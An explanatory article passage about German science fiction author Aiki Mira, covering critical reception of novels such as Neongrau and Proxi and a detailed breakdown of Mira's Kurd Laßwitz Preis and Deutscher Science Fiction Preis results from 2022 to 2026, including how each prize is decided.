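The best-known comment on Mira's novels comes from Andreas Eschbach, one of Germany's most successful science fiction authors. The writing in *Neongrau* fascinated him for its precise observation, sure choice of words and musical sentences. It reminded him of William Gibson, the American author whose *Neuromancer* (1984) did most to define cyberpunk, only "fresher, more modern".

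S. Fischer uses Eschbach's comment on *Neongrau*, which Polarise published, to advertise a different book, on its rights page for *Proxi. A Utopia of the End Times* (2024). The page also quotes the critic Horst Illmer, "I have seen the future of German science fiction", without indicating which book he had read. A publisher selects quotations to sell a novel and would leave out any reservations Eschbach or Illmer had, so these two are weak evidence of how critics in general received Mira's work.

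The Phantastik-Bestenliste, a monthly list of recommended fantastic fiction, is somewhat better evidence because publishers can't choose what is on it. *Titans Kinder* stayed on the list for months, according to *Aiki Mira*, and S. Fischer reports that *Proxi* led it for months.

gebauer gives the most detailed reading of the novels, and a sympathetic one. In gebauer's view, Mira's future societies largely fix in advance who has a say in how things develop. The characters get round this from the margins by taking over technology and rebuilding it for their own purposes, whether they want to play without limits, adapt their bodies to the climate or live with other species. This describes Dion and the biohackers of *Neurobiest* well. gebauer also concedes that the essays set an ideal and that the fiction comes closer to it in some places than in others.

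Of Mira's novels, *Neongrau* has reached the most people in audio form. Hörbuchmanufaktur Berlin released the audiobook, read by Esther Brandt, in 2023. In 2025 the public broadcaster WDR turned the novel into a cyberpunk radio serial, with a text by Mira. S. Fischer calls it an ARD series, which is also correct because WDR belongs to ARD, Germany's association of regional public broadcasters. Mira was still co-hosting the podcast on science fiction radio plays that year, so they knew the form well.

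S. Fischer has sold the world English rights in *Proxi* to Rosarium Publishing, a small American press. *Proxi* will be Mira's first novel in English. S. Fischer gives no publication date, and the translation does not seem to have appeared yet. Mira quoted from the novel in English at EuroCon in July 2026, but the speech's bibliography listed only the German edition.

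## Which prizes has Aiki Mira won, and how were they decided?

Mira's confirmed wins are three KLPs, two DSFPs and the Chrysalis Award, all from 2022 to 2024. The two German prizes, the KLP and the DSFP, work so differently that a book can win one and finish well down the list for the other, as *Neongrau* did in 2023.

### How the KLP and the DSFP work

The KLP has existed for 46 years and has up to ten categories. Its voters are authors, translators, editors, publishers, artists and specialist journalists who work professionally in the genre in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so Mira's colleagues and competitors vote on Mira's books.

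According to a press release from the Kurd Laßwitz Preis (2026), 87 eligible people sent in 534 proposals for this year's prize, which covered works from 2025. The most frequently proposed works went onto the ballot, along with five more backed by a preselection committee. Two nominees declined to stand, which left 86 nominations. All 290 eligible people then received voting papers, and 116 (40 per cent) took part over two months, the second-highest turnout in the prize's history.

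Voters give points to works instead of choosing one. The 91 people who voted on the novels gave out 961 points, an average of between ten and eleven each. Anyone who thinks that no work in a category deserves the prize can give points to "no prize". Small juries decide the radio play and translation categories. Only the work in first place wins a prize, and the other places just show the order of the points.

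The Science Fiction Club Deutschland (SFCD), a fan organisation founded in 1955, first awarded the DSFP in 1985. Its members voted on the winners for the first two years, and a committee of volunteers has chosen them since. According to SFCD's *The German Science Fiction Award (Information in English)*, the committee tries to read all the science fiction published in German. It considers only works written in German and first published professionally in the previous year. The best novel and the best short story each earn a medal and €1,000, the same amount as in 2022. Andreas Eschbach, the novelist who praised *Neongrau*, came up with the idea for the medal. The committee also ranks the other nominees and announces their places, but not their points.

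In the table, "finalist" means that a work was on the ballot and did not win.

| Year | Prize | Category | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DSFP | Short story | "Utopie27" | Won |
| 2022 | DSFP | Short story | "Das Universum ohne Eisbärin" | 2nd |
| 2022 | DSFP | Short story | "Vorsicht synthetisches Leben" | 5th |
| 2022 | KLP | Short story | "Utopie27" | Won |
| 2022 | KLP | Short story | "Das Universum ohne Eisbärin", "Vorsicht synthetisches Leben" | Finalists |
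| 2022 | KLP | Special prize, single achievement | *Am Anfang war das Bild* (with Uli Bendick and Mario Franke) | 2nd |
| 2023 | KLP | Novel | *Neongrau* | Won |
| 2023 | KLP | Novel | *Titans Kinder* | Finalist |
| 2023 | KLP | Short story | "Die Grenze der Welt", "Digital Detox", "Die Zukunft" | Finalists |
| 2023 | KLP | Non-fiction | "Was ist Queer\*SF?" | Finalist |
| 2023 | DSFP | Short story | "Die Grenze der Welt" | Won |
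| 2023 | DSFP | Novel | *Titans Kinder* | 4th |
| 2023 | DSFP | Novel | *Neongrau* | 5th |
| 2023 | Chrysalis Award | Newcomers | – | Won |
| 2024 | KLP | Novel | *Neurobiest* | Won |
| 2024 | KLP | Short story | "Nicht von dieser Welt" | Finalist |
| 2026 | KLP | Novel | *Denial of Service* | 3rd, 126 points |
| 2026 | KLP | Short story | "Ausreißende Sterne" | 5th, 86 points |
| 2026 | KLP | Non-fiction | "Utopische Körper" | 6th, 67 points |
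| 2026 | KLP | Radio play | *Neongrau* | Last, 3 points |

### Three stories in 2022

In April 2022, little more than a year after Mira began publishing, the DSFP committee nominated eight stories, including three by Mira. The Science Fiction Club Deutschland announced the result on 25 June. Mira's stories came first ("Utopie27"), second ("Das Universum ohne Eisbärin") and fifth ("Vorsicht synthetisches Leben"). Third place went to Janika Rehak's "Onkel Nate", from *Am Anfang war das Bild*, which Mira co-edited.

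The KLP voters also chose "Utopie27", from a ballot of ten that included the same three stories. The anthology came second of four candidates for the special prize for a single achievement. File 770's *Kurd Laßwitz Preis 2022 Finalists* (2022) lists two more nominations from the book, for Rehak's story and for Pia Biundo's translation of a story by Vlad Hernández.

Some accounts of Mira's career also say that Mira was the first author to have three stories nominated for both prizes in one year. This may be true but is unconfirmed. The committee's announcement of the nominees, printed in SFCD's *Andromeda Nachrichten 277* (2022), lists them alphabetically by author and doesn't mention a record. To confirm the claim, someone would have to compare the nominations for both prizes in every year since 1985.

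### *Neongrau* before voters and jury

Mira had even more nominations for the KLP the following year. File 770's *Kurd Laßwitz Award 2023 Finalists* (2023) lists six: two of the eleven novels, three of the ten stories and one of the three non-fiction texts. Only *Neongrau* won, as best novel. Having three stories on one ballot may have split the votes of Mira's supporters. The ceremony took place on 19 May 2023 at the MetropolCon convention in Berlin, according to *2023 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2023), a report in the American science fiction magazine Locus.

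The DSFP committee ranked the novels differently, placing *Athos 2643* by Nils Westerboer first, followed by books by Andreas Suchanek and Sven Haupt. Mira's *Titans Kinder* came fourth and *Neongrau* fifth out of twelve, according to Locus' *2023 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners* (2023).

The voters and the committee judged books from the same year, and seven novels, including *Athos 2643*, were up for both prizes. The voters ranked *Neongrau* above the other six, but the committee ranked three of those six above it, including Mira's own first novel. The different results were therefore not only due to different shortlists.

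The cause of the disagreement is less clear. The committee members try to read everything, while a KLP voter can give points to a novel without having read the other ten. This favors books and authors that voters have already heard of, which may have helped Mira, who had just won both prizes for short fiction. But *Neongrau* was not an obvious beneficiary. A small press had published it in December, about three months before the KLP announced its finalists, and it beat novels from much larger publishers such as Klett-Cotta, Knaur and Fischer Tor.

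The results also don't show how far apart the two verdicts were, because a ranking doesn't include margins. Fifth place could mean that *Neongrau* narrowly missed the DSFP or that nobody on the committee seriously considered it for the prize. The committee had chosen the twelve novels from a whole year's publications, so even fifth place was a recommendation. The results don't settle which judgement was better, because neither group has to apply a published standard of quality.

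For short stories, the committee gave Mira first place for "Die Grenze der Welt", while the voters preferred "Die Nachrichtenmacher" by Uwe Hermann. This result rules out the simple explanation that the committee liked Mira's work less than the voters did. Both stories came from issue 44 of *Exodus*, but Hermann's was not among the seven that the committee nominated.

### The other DSFP win and the Chrysalis Award

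On its rights page for *Proxi*, S. Fischer credits Mira's short stories with "multiple German Science Fiction Awards as well as the Kurd Laßwitz Prize". The two DSFP wins, in 2022 and 2023, account for "multiple". One of them was for "Die Grenze der Welt", which File 770 (2023) translates as "The Limit of the World". The Kurd Laßwitz Prize was for "Utopie27". None of Mira's novels is known to have won the DSFP.

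Mira also won the Chrysalis Award, which is given to an author rather than a particular book, in 2023. The only source for the date is *Aiki Mira*, the note from the French publisher Asiathèque, which mentions the award in the same sentence as that year's KLP for *Neongrau*. The year is plausible for a newcomers' award, since Mira had then been publishing for only about two years.

### *Neurobiest* and *Proxi*

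In 2024, *Neurobiest* won the KLP novel category from a shortlist of eight, making Mira the winner for the second year in a row. "Nicht von dieser Welt" ("not of this world"), from issue 32 of the magazine *Nova*, was among the eleven shortlisted stories. Locus' *2024 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Shortlist* (2024) says a jury chooses the winners, but this is wrong for novels and stories, which the KLP puts to a vote.

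*Proxi*, a 2024 novel, was eligible in 2025 but apparently did not win the KLP. When the host of the Confluences festival listed Mira's prizes that September, in *Confluences 2025*, she named only *Neongrau* and *Neurobiest* as winning novels. *Proxi*, Mira's first book with a large publisher, thus seems to have done less well with the voters than the two before it. The SFCD presented the 2025 DSFP at BuchmesseCon that October. It is unclear how the committee ranked *Proxi*, or *Denial of Service* a year later.

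### The 2026 vote

The KLP published its results on 10 May 2026, with points for every nominee. Mira was on the ballot in four categories and won none.

*Denial of Service* came closest, finishing third of ten novels with 126 points, three behind Tom Hillenbrand's *Thanatopia*. Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham* won with 204 points. Westerboer's *Athos 2643* had lost to *Neongrau* in the KLP vote three years earlier. Westerboer has now beaten Mira once with the DSFP committee and once with the KLP voters, which is another reason not to read the 2023 results as a fixed difference in taste between the two groups.

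The short story category was much closer. Mira's "Ausreißende Sterne" finished fifth of thirteen with 86 points, 25 fewer than the winner, "Nano Godt" by Yvonne Tunnat. Another story from the same anthology, *Andymonaden*, came sixth. The anthology's editor, Michael Wehren, came second for two of the special prizes, missing one by only six points.

"Utopische Körper" came sixth of ten in non-fiction with 67 points, against 151 for a reference work on German-language science fiction from 1933 to 1945. The essay competed mostly with books, including *Zukunft ohne Angst* by Mira's podcast partner Isabella Hermann, which came fourth with 110. The version on the ballot appeared in the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2025* with a subtitle about Africanfuturism and Queer\*SF, so it may differ from the essay Mira wrote for SWR.

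Mira's worst result was for the radio serial of *Neongrau*, which finished last in its category with 3 points. The winner, *Kind aus Seide* ("child of silk"), had 42, and "no prize" had 10. The serial was the only one of that year's 86 nominations to finish below "no prize". A jury of six radio writers, directors and other specialists made the decision, not the voters who had chosen the novel in 2023. With so few jurors, one or two could easily have put "no prize" ahead of the serial. But the six gave out 163 points in all, so 3 points also means that hardly any of them supported it. They were judging Martin Zylka's direction as well as Mira's text, and the points don't show which of the two they disliked.
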